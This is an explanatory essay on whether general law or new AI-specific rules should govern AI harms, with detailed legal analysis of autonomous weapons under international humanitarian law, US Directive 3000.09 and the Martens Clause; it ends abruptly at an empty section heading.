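# When existing law covers AI harms and when new rules are needed

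## How general law reaches a new technology, and how it can fall short

Most of the law that governs harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) predates the AI systems involved. In peacetime, it is chiefly tort law, which lets people who are wrongfully harmed sue for compensation; product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products; and general statutes on matters such as fraud. In war, it is international humanitarian law (IHL), whose rules are found mainly in the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and custom. Legislatures have begun to add statutes written for AI, and diplomats are discussing a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Whether these additions are necessary depends on how much existing law already covers.

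Two debates concern that question. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In a paper to that body, the Russian Federation (2024) wrote that existing international law, including international humanitarian law, applies fully to such weapons and does not need to be adapted to them. In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether AI companies should be liable for harm their models cause. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the European Union already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, as reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opponents of these positions want new law, in the form of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and an EU statute on AI liability.

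Russia relies on law that predates AI, while Kokalari relied on a statute written for AI, parts of which are not yet in force. Both treat the law on the books as sufficient, which raises the question of what it is sufficient to do.

### How an old rule covers a new thing

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. The legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) retells the joke in *Recurring Dilemmas* to make the point that a new object seldom needs a rule of its own. Contract law still governs the sale of a newly invented device, and tort law still applies if someone hits a neighbour with it. The law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) say in *Structuring Techlaw* that existing law can handle most new technologies most of the time.

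A judge can often apply an old rule to a new technology just by reading its words. A bylaw that bans vehicles from a park covers a car with electric windows, even if its drafters knew only hand cranks. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used this bylaw to show that a rule's words don't settle every case. An ordinary car clearly counts as a "vehicle", but competent lawyers disagree about roller skates and toy cars. A careful drafter can reduce that kind of doubt by listing what counts. The philosopher Frederick Waismann described another kind that no drafter can remove, because something may always appear that nobody had conceived of when the rule was written. Bennett Moses attributes the special difficulty of new technology to this second kind of doubt, which can make a rule unclear even though the lawmaker made no mistake.

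When the wording of a law doesn't settle a question, courts reason by analogy. They ask what the new thing most resembles and apply the rules for that, which can determine who pays. In the nineteenth century, the Illinois courts had to decide whether a railway line was more like a public highway or private land, because the answer affected who bore the loss when trains hit livestock. Bennett Moses notes that they gave opposite answers in two cases, and the railway won both. Courts face a similar choice with software. If a medical program that gives bad advice counts as a product, its maker may face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. If it counts as a service, the injured patient has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Crootof and Ard suggest that a military lawyer could similarly read the old prohibition on indiscriminate weapons as barring an autonomous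 weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Some rules apply to new technology with little need for analogy because their drafters deliberately left them open. Unlike a speed limit, which is set in advance, "reasonable care" is defined by whoever later hears the case, so a jury in 2026 can ask what a careful developer would have tested for in 2026. The negligence standard is partly a product of technological change. On Crootof and Ard's account, an injured person in early tort cases mainly had to prove that the defendant caused the injury. Industrial machinery then multiplied accidents, and courts began to require proof of carelessness as well, possibly to protect young industries. General law can therefore adapt without a legislature, but the adaptation can leave some people worse off, as it did here for those injured by the machines.

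A rule can also be too general to give much guidance, as Bennett Moses shows with the example of car brakes. A law requiring anti-lock brakes excludes any better brake that engineers invent later. A law requiring cars to stop within a set distance allows every kind of brake, but it would still exclude an imaginary car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A legislator could go further and enact only the underlying purpose, as a duty to act so as to preserve human life, but although that duty would cover every future car, it would give a manufacturer almost no guidance on how to build one.

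### Liability, regulation and the role of courts

Tort and product liability apply mainly after harm occurs, when the injured person sues and a court orders compensation. Safety regulation imposes duties beforehand, such as testing, reporting and audits. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires a company to produce evidence that a new drug is safe before marketing it. Liability can also reduce harm, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But that incentive depends on victims being able to prove their case and the defendant having the money to pay.

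The argument in Brussels partly involves this distinction between safety regulation and liability. The AI Act is largely safety regulation, while the proposal that the European Commission withdrew in 2025, and that Socialist members want back, concerned liability. When the Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody excuses the maker of an exploding phone charger by calling the charger innovative, she was talking about who pays afterwards, which even a complete safety code would not settle.

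The argument that courts will sensibly extend old rules, case by case, is much weaker in international law, where few cases reach a court. A domestic court can hear a claim whether or not the defendant agrees to appear, and the state will enforce its judgment. International courts mostly depend on the consent of the states before them, and none has automatic jurisdiction over every state that fights a war. Crootof and Ard describe a group of experts who considered whether the ban on attacking civilian objects protects civilian data. The experts reasoned that data is not an "object" because it is neither visible nor tangible. Under that reading, an army is barred from destroying a bank branch but may destroy the bank's records. In a domestic dispute, a depositor could challenge such a reading in court, and a judge might reject it. In war, the reading is more likely to stand until enough states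 adopt another. International law still shapes conduct without a judge, since states observe most of it most of the time.

International instruments also differ in legal force. A treaty or protocol legally binds only the states that join it, while a declaration or code of conduct creates no legal duties, though governments may write its terms into military manuals or later turn it into a treaty. The difference matters enough to negotiators that the CCW conference of November 2026 told its experts to draft an "instrument" and, as the legal news service Jurist reported, put off deciding whether it would be binding.

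### The law of the horse

The best-known argument against writing law for a particular technology is Frank Easterbrook's *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, had agreed to speak about property in cyberspace at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, and he argued that there was no such subject. Courts decide many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, racing, kicks and veterinary care. Easterbrook thought a course that collected those cases would be shallow, because the principles that decide them belong to contract, tort and property law, and even students planning to work in the horse trade would do better to study those fields.

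His more practical objection was that lawyers predict technology badly. He said that what little he knew about networks would be out of date in five years, if not five months, so any law tailored to them would be wasted effort. Courts had not even settled how copyright applied to the photocopier; the Supreme Court had split four to four on the question.

Easterbrook's advice was to do "by and large, nothing," but he went on to recommend several measures. If computer networks had made a legal right unclear, lawmakers should clarify it so that people could bargain over it. Where no property right existed, as with internet domain names, they should create one. Because legislators often err, they should assign rights in whichever way is easiest to reverse. For example, an author who holds the right to distribute a work electronically can always give it away, but if a statute abolishes that right,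 private contracts can hardly restore it.

This program assumes that the people affected can bargain, but much of the harm AI does falls on strangers. Neither a pedestrian hit by a driverless car nor the residents of a house that an autonomous weapon strikes by mistake have a contract with the maker. They can't correct a bad initial rule through a later transaction, so the rule's content matters more than Easterbrook's copyright examples suggest.

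Lawrence Lessig replied to the Chicago talk in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), which set out to show that cyberspace could teach something about law in general. He argued that ordinary rules depend on physical facts that nobody bothered to write down. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop because the clerk can see that the customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s could not see their visitors, and checking ages was so expensive that the Supreme Court held an attempt to require it unconstitutional. Privacy rests on similar facts, since a shopper notices a guard following them down the aisle and can leave, whereas a website records every click without the visitor knowing, so the visitor has no chance to refuse.

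Lessig described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, market prices, and what he called architecture, the built or natural features of a place that make some acts easy and others impossible. Online, the architecture is code. Engineers can rewrite code, and governments can push them to do so. When an old rule no longer works, lawmakers can therefore change either the rule or the technology so that the rule works again. For AI, they could leave negligence law as it is and require developers to keep the logs that an injured person would need as evidence.

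The two positions are more compatible than their reputations suggest. Easterbrook gives good reasons to begin with the general rule. Lessig's examples show how to tell when that rule will fail, by identifying the unstated fact it relied on and checking whether that fact still holds. For AI, the obvious assumption to check is that a human made each harmful decision and can be asked why.

### Kinds of legal gap

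There is a legal gap when existing law does not cover a harm, when it is unclear whether it does, or when it covers the harm but provides no effective remedy. Bennett Moses used the history of railways, in vitro fertilisation and computers to identify four ways a technology creates a legal problem.

A new technology may make possible something that calls for a special rule to ban, limit or encourage it. Deepfakes, which are videos fabricated by AI, are an example. According to Crootof and Ard, about a year after the public first became aware of deepfakes, the US Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to notify the congressional intelligence committees of foreign ones aimed at American elections.

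In other cases a rule exists, but lawyers are unsure how it applies. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth, so a rule awarding custody to "the mother" no longer had a clear meaning. "Author" becomes unclear in much the same way when an AI system generates a picture.

A rule can also clearly apply to a new technology but cover too much or too little. US regulations require commercial truck drivers to stop for at least ten hours a day to rest, a requirement that covers too much if it is applied to a truck with no driver. Crootof and Ard observe that several consumer, cybersecurity and data-protection laws may all apply to a driverless car and together still protect its passengers' privacy too little.

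Finally, a rule may become obsolete. The rest requirement covers too much when some trucks are driverless, and it would serve no purpose if all of them were. A rule can also become obsolete because people's behavior changes. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which was then done on tape. The act's definitions excluded computer hard drives, and therefore MP3 players, and within six years it was effectively obsolete. A rule may also still have a purpose but become too expensive to enforce, which is a common complaint about copyright on the internet.

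Crootof and Ard instead classify problems by the type of uncertainty involved. Application uncertainty is about what the law is, normative uncertainty is about what it should be, and institutional uncertainty is about who should decide. They illustrate all three with a driverless car on a motorway. The application question is whether a speed limit written for human drivers covers the car. The normative question is whether it should, which depends on the limit's purpose. A limit meant to allow for slow human reactions gives a reason to exempt the car, while one meant to save fuel does not. The institutional question is whether a court, a legislature or the road-safety agency should decide. A court can extend the rule but cannot write a new code, a legislature can write one but lacks expertise, and the agency knows more about roads than about robotics.

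This distinction helps explain why people often talk past one another. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that states in the weapons debate largely agree that IHL applies. Russia's statement that it applies "fully" therefore doesn't address the normative complaint of the governments that want a treaty. IHL places its duties on states and individuals, not machines, and these governments think this leaves nobody accountable for some harms. There is also an institutional dispute, because a forum that works by consensus lets any state veto the answer.

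The label given to a legal problem can also influence the choice of remedy. Crootof and Ard use "gap" only when it is unclear that any law applies, and "overlap" when several laws apply and conflict. A houseboat can be seen as an overlap, because it is both a house and a boat, or as a gap, because it is something new that is neither. Calling it an overlap favours clarifying the old rules, and calling it a gap favours writing new ones. People who say there is a gap in AI law have often already decided that it needs new rules.

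### Waiting and legislating early

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) offers the strongest recent defence of waiting, arguing that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general." Legislators lack the detailed, changing knowledge that a good AI rule would require, and they have to fix definitions before anyone knows which ones matter. Large technology companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and the means to do it. Amending a rule is so slow that agencies avoid trying, and in the meantime the rule may lock in early designs. Dickinson also points to a long record of alarm over new things, from the printing press to comic books and video games.

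The Audio Home Recording Act shows the risk of tying a legal definition to one generation of devices. Crootof and Ard recount that in the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed whole legal regimes for weather modification because they expected the technology to arrive soon, but it never did. Waiting would also let lawmakers learn from the harms that actually occur.

But by the time lawmakers understand a new technology, they may be unable to act. Crootof and Ard cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed in 1981 that people cannot foresee a technology's social consequences while it is young, and cannot easily control it once those consequences appear, because too much has come to depend on it. Without early security rules, manufacturers sold household appliances and voting machines that hackers can break into, and nobody now wants to pay to replace them.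 The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert talks on autonomous weapons, made the same point when he told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that "we will be overtaken by technological developments." Early rules can also give companies and potential victims some certainty about their duties and rights before an accident, a point that Easterbrook's own argument for clear entitlements supports.

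Both camps appeal to the theory that small, concentrated interests organise better than the general public. Dickinson concludes that industry will capture whatever statute a legislature passes. Crootof and Ard conclude that industry will stop the legislature from passing one. They give the good example of leaded petrol, which doctors and officials recognised as dangerous in the 1920s. The companies that profited from it held off regulation for more than fifty years. Crootof and Ard also point out that wrongly restricting a safe product is easier to correct than wrongly leaving a harmful one alone. The maker of a restricted product has every reason to prove the regulator wrong, while people harmed by an unregulated one are usually scattered and may not know what hurt them. Precaution also harms people, though, such as patients who die while a useful cancer drug is still in testing.

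The risk of waiting to legislate depends on the harm. If injuries are limited, visible and compensable, a legislature can learn a great deal from a few years of ordinary lawsuits while the harm stays tolerable. But a later judgment does little to repair injuries that are irreversible or too large for any defendant to pay for. Waiting also has different effects in domestic law and in war. Domestic courts keep hearing claims while a parliament hesitates over AI, but while states negotiating under the CCW hesitate over autonomous weapons, the main interpreters of the existing rules are the legal advisers of the armed forces that use those weapons.

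## Applying the rules on targeting to autonomous weapons

Those legal advisers work mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the core targeting rules as customary law. The protocol doesn't mention autonomy. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so lawyers have to work out what those people must do when they launch a weapon that will select its own targets.

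The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and helps develop it, went through the rules one by one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Software can detect a vehicle, but in the ICRC's view a human has to determine whether attacking it is lawful. Someone who fires a guided missile usually knows what the target is. An autonomous weapon instead strikes whatever matches a target profile, a general description such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of armoured vehicle. The user doesn't choose the particular vehicle and probably won't know when or where the strike will happen.

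Many autonomous weapons are simple, and armed forces already use them. By the ICRC's definition, a landmine that explodes when someone steps on it is a crude autonomous weapon. So are some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Software that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition.

### Weapons that are unlawful in themselves

Article 35 of the protocol prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The rule mainly protects soldiers and concerns what a weapon does to the human body. Autonomy hardly affects how it applies, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a program aimed it. Government lawyers can assess the ammunition before the weapon enters service, as they would for any other weapon.

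Customary law also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and article 51 forbids attacks that use them. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Again, the government has to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate before fielding it, considering the circumstances in which its forces would normally use it. For an ordinary missile, much depends on whether it lands where the crew aimed it. If the weapon selects the target after launch, its target profile must also describe lawful targets, its sensor must detect the right features, and its software must respond to them correctly.

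The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon fails this test if its user can't understand, predict or explain what it will do, and that using such a weapon would be "tantamount to blind firing". It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning after launch, and about complex swarms whose behaviour engineers can describe only in probabilities. It concludes that such weapons would probably be unlawful in any setting.

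Other lawyers read the ban more narrowly. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes, because there would be no civilians for it to hit. On this view, very few autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, and the legality of the rest depends on where and how commanders use them.

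The ICRC's test also requires both prediction and explanation. An officer who has watched a system perform in thousands of trials may be able to predict its behaviour without being able to explain it. Existing law more plausibly requires prediction, since nobody can limit effects that they can't foresee. The case for requiring an explanation is weaker, except where trials can't reproduce the conditions of battle.

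### Distinction

Articles 48, 51 and 52 require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. The people who plan, order or carry out an attack must make that judgement. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

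A warship is a military objective by nature and will almost certainly still be one tomorrow. A hotel is a military objective by use while troops are sleeping there, and it normally regains its protection when they leave. Target profiles are therefore much more suitable for some objects than for others. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and movements of an enemy submarine. Such a weapon is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon that looks for utility trucks converted to military use could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

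People are harder to classify than objects because their legal status depends on what they are doing and why. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy can be a lawful target during the theft. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering becomes protected within seconds. There is no agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada, among others, treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

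Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger officer, shares this concern. *We Shot the Wrong People* describes a child crouched beside a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. His own experience also shows the limits of human judgement. In Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, he authorised fire on the wrong location and two Rangers were hurt. He accepts that software that flags contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

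### How the risk changes after launch

A simplified example shows why the delay between launch and strike matters. Suppose a commander launches a drone programmed to attack one model of military truck anywhere in a district. At launch, 20 vehicles in the district match the profile. Nineteen are military and one is civilian. If the drone never misses and is equally likely to strike any matching vehicle, the expected share of wrongful strikes is 1/20, or 5%.

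Six hours later, some army trucks have left and civilians have driven others in. Only 12 of the 20 matching vehicles are now military, so the expected share of wrongful strikes is 8/20, or 40%. If the drone strikes five different trucks, the chance that it hits at least one civilian truck rises from 25% to about 95%.

The drone works as well as it did at launch, and a more accurate warhead wouldn't help, but a time limit would. If the mix of trucks changed at a steady rate, the share of wrongful strikes would be about 11% after one hour, so shutting the drone down then would avoid the later risk. A limit on area could also help by keeping the drone out of a neighbouring district where civilians drive most of the trucks.

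IHL sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk or on the time a weapon may spend searching. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and if they still doubt whether something normally used by civilians has become a military objective, they must presume that it has not. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. A commander who knew that an evacuation convoy would arrive at noon had to take it into account when planning the launch. If the convoy came as a complete surprise, the launch may have been lawful even though the drone later killed civilians.

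Governments can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the law limits how long and over what area a weapon may search. One government may say that it already does, because no reasonable commander would leave this drone searching for six hours. Another may say that the law sets no such limit and only requires commanders to consider the circumstances, so a six-hour search over an empty sea would be lawful.

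The ICRC takes the strict view that an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. One known civilian truck among 20 might be enough to make the launch itself indiscriminate. A government with a looser reading could reply that a 5% error rate may be better than a pilot would achieve, and that the law does not treat every honest mistake by a pilot as a violation.

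Part of the disagreement is about when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack that starts when a human activates the weapon. On that reading, the commander would have to establish before launch that every possible strike would be lawful. But lawyers could also treat the whole flight as one attack, or say that an attack starts only when the weapon detects a target. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle which reading is right.

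### Proportionality

Even a strike on a real military truck can be unlawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whoever plans or orders the attack has to make this comparison beforehand, using the information reasonably available.

The user of an autonomous weapon may not know at launch how much civilian harm a strike would cause or how much military advantage it would bring. A truck on an empty road and a truck parked outside a clinic match the same target profile. Striking the second could kill patients and also leave a town without medical care, and attackers have to count indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. The military advantage also changes, because destroying a supply truck may matter a great deal during an offensive and very little once the unit it supplied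 has withdrawn. The ICRC concludes that the user must ensure in advance that every possible strike would be proportionate, which is especially difficult in cities.

A long-standing dispute over how to assess military advantage makes this harder. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and several other countries hold that it should be judged from the attack as a whole, not from its separate parts. With a weapon that makes many strikes, that approach might allow a valuable strike to offset one that couldn't be justified on its own. The ICRC accepts a version of it when the strikes serve a common objective, as when a group of loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, is sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. The twenty trucks in the earlier example are on unrelated journeys and don't form one objective, so each strike would need its own justification.

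### Precautions in attack

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties extend only to what is feasible, meaning practically possible given military and humanitarian considerations.

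Autonomy has its greatest effect on the duty to cancel an attack. An operator watching a video feed can call off a strike when a school bus pulls up beside the targeted truck, but nobody can do so if the weapon has no communications link after launch. Yet one of the main reasons armies want autonomy is to keep weapons useful when that link is lost, which is also when the duty to cancel is hardest to fulfil. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that most drones become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts them off from their operators.

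The ICRC says the attacker can't use the weapon's design as an excuse. If another available weapon would let a person intervene or leave time for a warning, article 57 may require the attacker to use it. A self-destruct mechanism reduces the danger but does not by itself satisfy the duty under article 57.

The same rule can also favour autonomous weapons. If the realistic alternative to the truck drone is an artillery barrage on the road, and the drone would kill fewer civilians, article 57 gives the commander a reason, and perhaps an obligation, to use the drone.

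### The case that these rules are enough

Russia told the CCW in 2024 that IHL needs no adaptation for autonomous weapons. The United States made a fuller case in working papers to the CCW's experts in 2018 and 2019, and Schmitt has defended much of it in academic work. Their argument starts from the fact that IHL is technology-neutral, which the ICRC accepts. But the ICRC objects that governments derive different limits from the same general words, as they would in the truck example, and that developers and commanders need to know which limits apply.

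Defenders of existing law also say that it already prohibits the uses that should worry people. Launching the truck drone for six hours when an evacuation is due would violate articles 51 and 57 without any new treaty. Fixed limits could also ban uses that do no harm. A rule against operating near any civilians would rule out a precise autonomous weapon even where every alternative was worse.

The ICRC partly accepts the first point, since it derives most of its recommended limits from existing IHL. A treaty may still be needed to spell out those limits. If commanders can lawfully use autonomous weapons only within tight limits on targets, time and area, and governments don't agree on what those limits are, a rule requiring every strike to be lawful gives little practical guidance. The history of landmines supports the ICRC. The general rules on distinction already applied to mines, yet states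 saw a need for specific restrictions in 1980 and again in 1996. Most then concluded that restrictions were not protecting civilians well enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The most appealing argument for existing law is that precise machines may obey it better than people do. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, partly because forces with less need to protect themselves have less reason to fire immediately. An army that sends a drone can wait to be sure of a target without risking a soldier's life. The ICRC replies that war makes these systems less reliable, because enemies will hack, jam and deceive them. Precision also doesn't correct a bad target profile, because a precise weapon, like the drone in the truck example, will still hit a vehicle that matches it.

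The argument from precision is fairly convincing for missile defence and naval warfare, where a profile identifies the target well. It is much less convincing for trucks and remains unproven for people. Settling it would require error rates from real combat for both humans and machines, which armed forces rarely publish.

According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. Defenders of existing law can reasonably cite this as evidence that armies have worked out sensible limits without a treaty. But the ICRC expects these limits to weaken as armies add AI to targeting, develop swarms and attack a wider range of targets, which gives some support to the case for new rules.

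CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. It also reports that Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous drone with its V2U, although no country has fielded one that is autonomous from start to finish. In the United States, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

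Even if autonomous weapons fully complied with the targeting rules, some questions would remain, including whether the principles of humanity allow a machine to select people to kill and who is responsible when it selects the wrong people.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In principle, a review can solve much of the problem before anyone uses the weapon. A reviewer could approve the truck drone for one-hour flights over open desert and reject it for use near towns. The ICRC says that a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it wants in a treaty.

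In practice, reviews are a weak safeguard. Only a small minority of the states that joined the protocol are known to have a standing procedure for them. No official count exists, because article 36 doesn't require governments to report whether they conduct reviews or to publish the results. The government that wants the weapon also judges whether it is lawful, usually in secret and with no outside check.

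The United States isn't bound by article 36 but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and it keeps at least part of the process secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss how the Pentagon's special review process for autonomous weapons applied to any particular system. Secrecy helps keep a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but it also prevents other governments from knowing whether a review led to real limits, or comparing their own standards with those of the reviewing state.

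Learning systems create a further difficulty because a review covers the weapon as it worked during testing. The ICRC says that a state must review the weapon again if later training or a software update changes how it selects or engages targets. Repeating the review would be possible but slow for a drone whose manufacturer updates it every week, and someone would have to decide which updates are significant. If the system continues to learn during a mission, the state cannot review it again before the next strike. The reviewer would have to establish beforehand that every change the software could make would be lawful, or refuse to approve that kind of learning.

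It can also be unclear what the reviewer should examine. CSIS argues that the important software is increasingly outside the munition, in systems that combine sensor data and assign targets to many drones at once. In Ukraine, a system called Delta already connects drones, satellites and other sensors, though people still decide whether to strike. If such software began selecting targets itself, a review of each drone and its warhead would miss the software making those selections. CSIS therefore wants the Pentagon to treat that software as a weapon system in its own right.

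### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor mentions a "human in the loop". Officials who propose such a weapon must take it through a demanding senior review, unless an exemption applies. When the new version came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

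The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. In the truck example, one officer might say that choosing the profile, the district and the launch time was enough, while another might insist on watching each strike. The wording is consistent with both views, so it has the same weakness as the general rules of IHL.

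On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. CSIS reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to make the update and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the order raised concerns among Democrats in Congress that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input.

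The Pentagon has adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If vendors can't set their own limits, more depends on what IHL and the directive prohibit.

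Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require systems to keep records of how they select targets, allow operators to intervene or stop them, and function as expected in realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The military would have to record failures and near misses in a central database, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on error rates. But the office that would oversee the testing faces a two-thirds budget cut under the Pentagon's spending request.

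The Pentagon also plans to have a new command for autonomous warfare ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials intend to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the Pentagon's memo.

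## The Martens Clause as a limit on weapons no treaty names

People who object to machines selecting humans to kill, even in attacks that comply with the targeting rules, usually base their legal case on the Martens Clause. Under the clause, people in war are still protected by custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers their case. Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether the last two can make a weapon illegal.

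### From The Hague to the draft on autonomous weapons

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. According to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), the conference had stalled over how much authority an occupying army should have over local people. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of occupiers, while smaller states thought the proposed rules did too little for civilians. Martens offered a declaration that, until states had a more complete code, principles of international law would protect people in cases the treaty left out. Civilians who took up arms against an occupier could then claim at least the protection of those principles. The senior Belgian delegate announced that he could now vote for two articles he had opposed. A minority of scholars think the compromise mainly served Russia,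 an expanding empire that wanted favourable rules on occupation.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 include the clause only in their articles on withdrawal, so that a state that leaves the treaties is still under some restraint. Additional Protocol I gave it a wider role in 1977. Article 1(2), among the protocol's general principles, applies the clause to civilians and combatants in cases that the protocol and other agreements do not cover. The ICRC's commentary explains that no code can be complete and that the clause's principles should apply to later technology. The CCW repeats the clause in its preamble, which creates no duties but can guide how lawyers interpret the rest of the treaty.

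In December 2025, the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) provisionally agreed on draft elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) reproduces the preamble's version of the Martens Clause almost word for word, but puts it in a numbered paragraph beside the statement that IHL applies fully to these weapons. This placement could give the clause more weight if the text became a treaty.

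### What the clause could mean for one weapon

An army might want to use a small drone that attacks any person whose shape, heat and movement match the profile of a soldier carrying a rifle. It would use the drone along a stretch of front where no civilians remain. If the drone also reliably spared the wounded and anyone who surrendered, which is a generous assumption, its use would break none of the ordinary targeting rules.

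No treaty names this drone. Many lawyers would conclude that states may therefore use it, because they hold that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. They generalise this principle from the *Lotus* case of 1927. Turkey had prosecuted an officer of the *Lotus*, a French steamer, after it hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight people. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed, saying that nobody could presume restrictions on the independence of states.

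At a minimum, the Martens Clause stops a government from arguing that a weapon is lawful simply because no treaty forbids it. Britain argued that the clause does no more than this in its pleadings for the International Court of Justice (1996) opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that anyone who calls a weapon illegal must still identify a rule of customary law against it. On this reading, the army would have to test its drone against custom as well as treaties, and it could use the drone because it passes both tests. The *Lotus* principle would still apply, with custom counted among the possible prohibitions. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading also leaves humanity and public conscience with no function, because custom binds states even without the clause.

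The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued that when a rule of IHL is unclear, lawyers should choose the meaning that best fits humanity and public conscience. It is unclear, for example, whether a commander can meet the duty to verify targets by approving a profile for the whole front. Cassese's approach favours the more protective answer, which might require an operator to confirm each person before a strike. This approach could severely restrict the drone's use, but it could not override a clear rule that allowed it.

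Other lawyers treat humanity and public conscience as legal limits in themselves. On this view, if killing people based on sensor data offends either one, the drone is illegal even when it kills only enemy soldiers on an empty battlefield. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg supported this view in its 1948 trial of executives from the Krupp steel and arms company. It called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and described it as a legal yardstick for cases that specific rules leave out. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews says much the same, although in 2018 the ICRC acknowledged continuing debate over whether this standard is legally binding or only ethical.

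### How judges have used it

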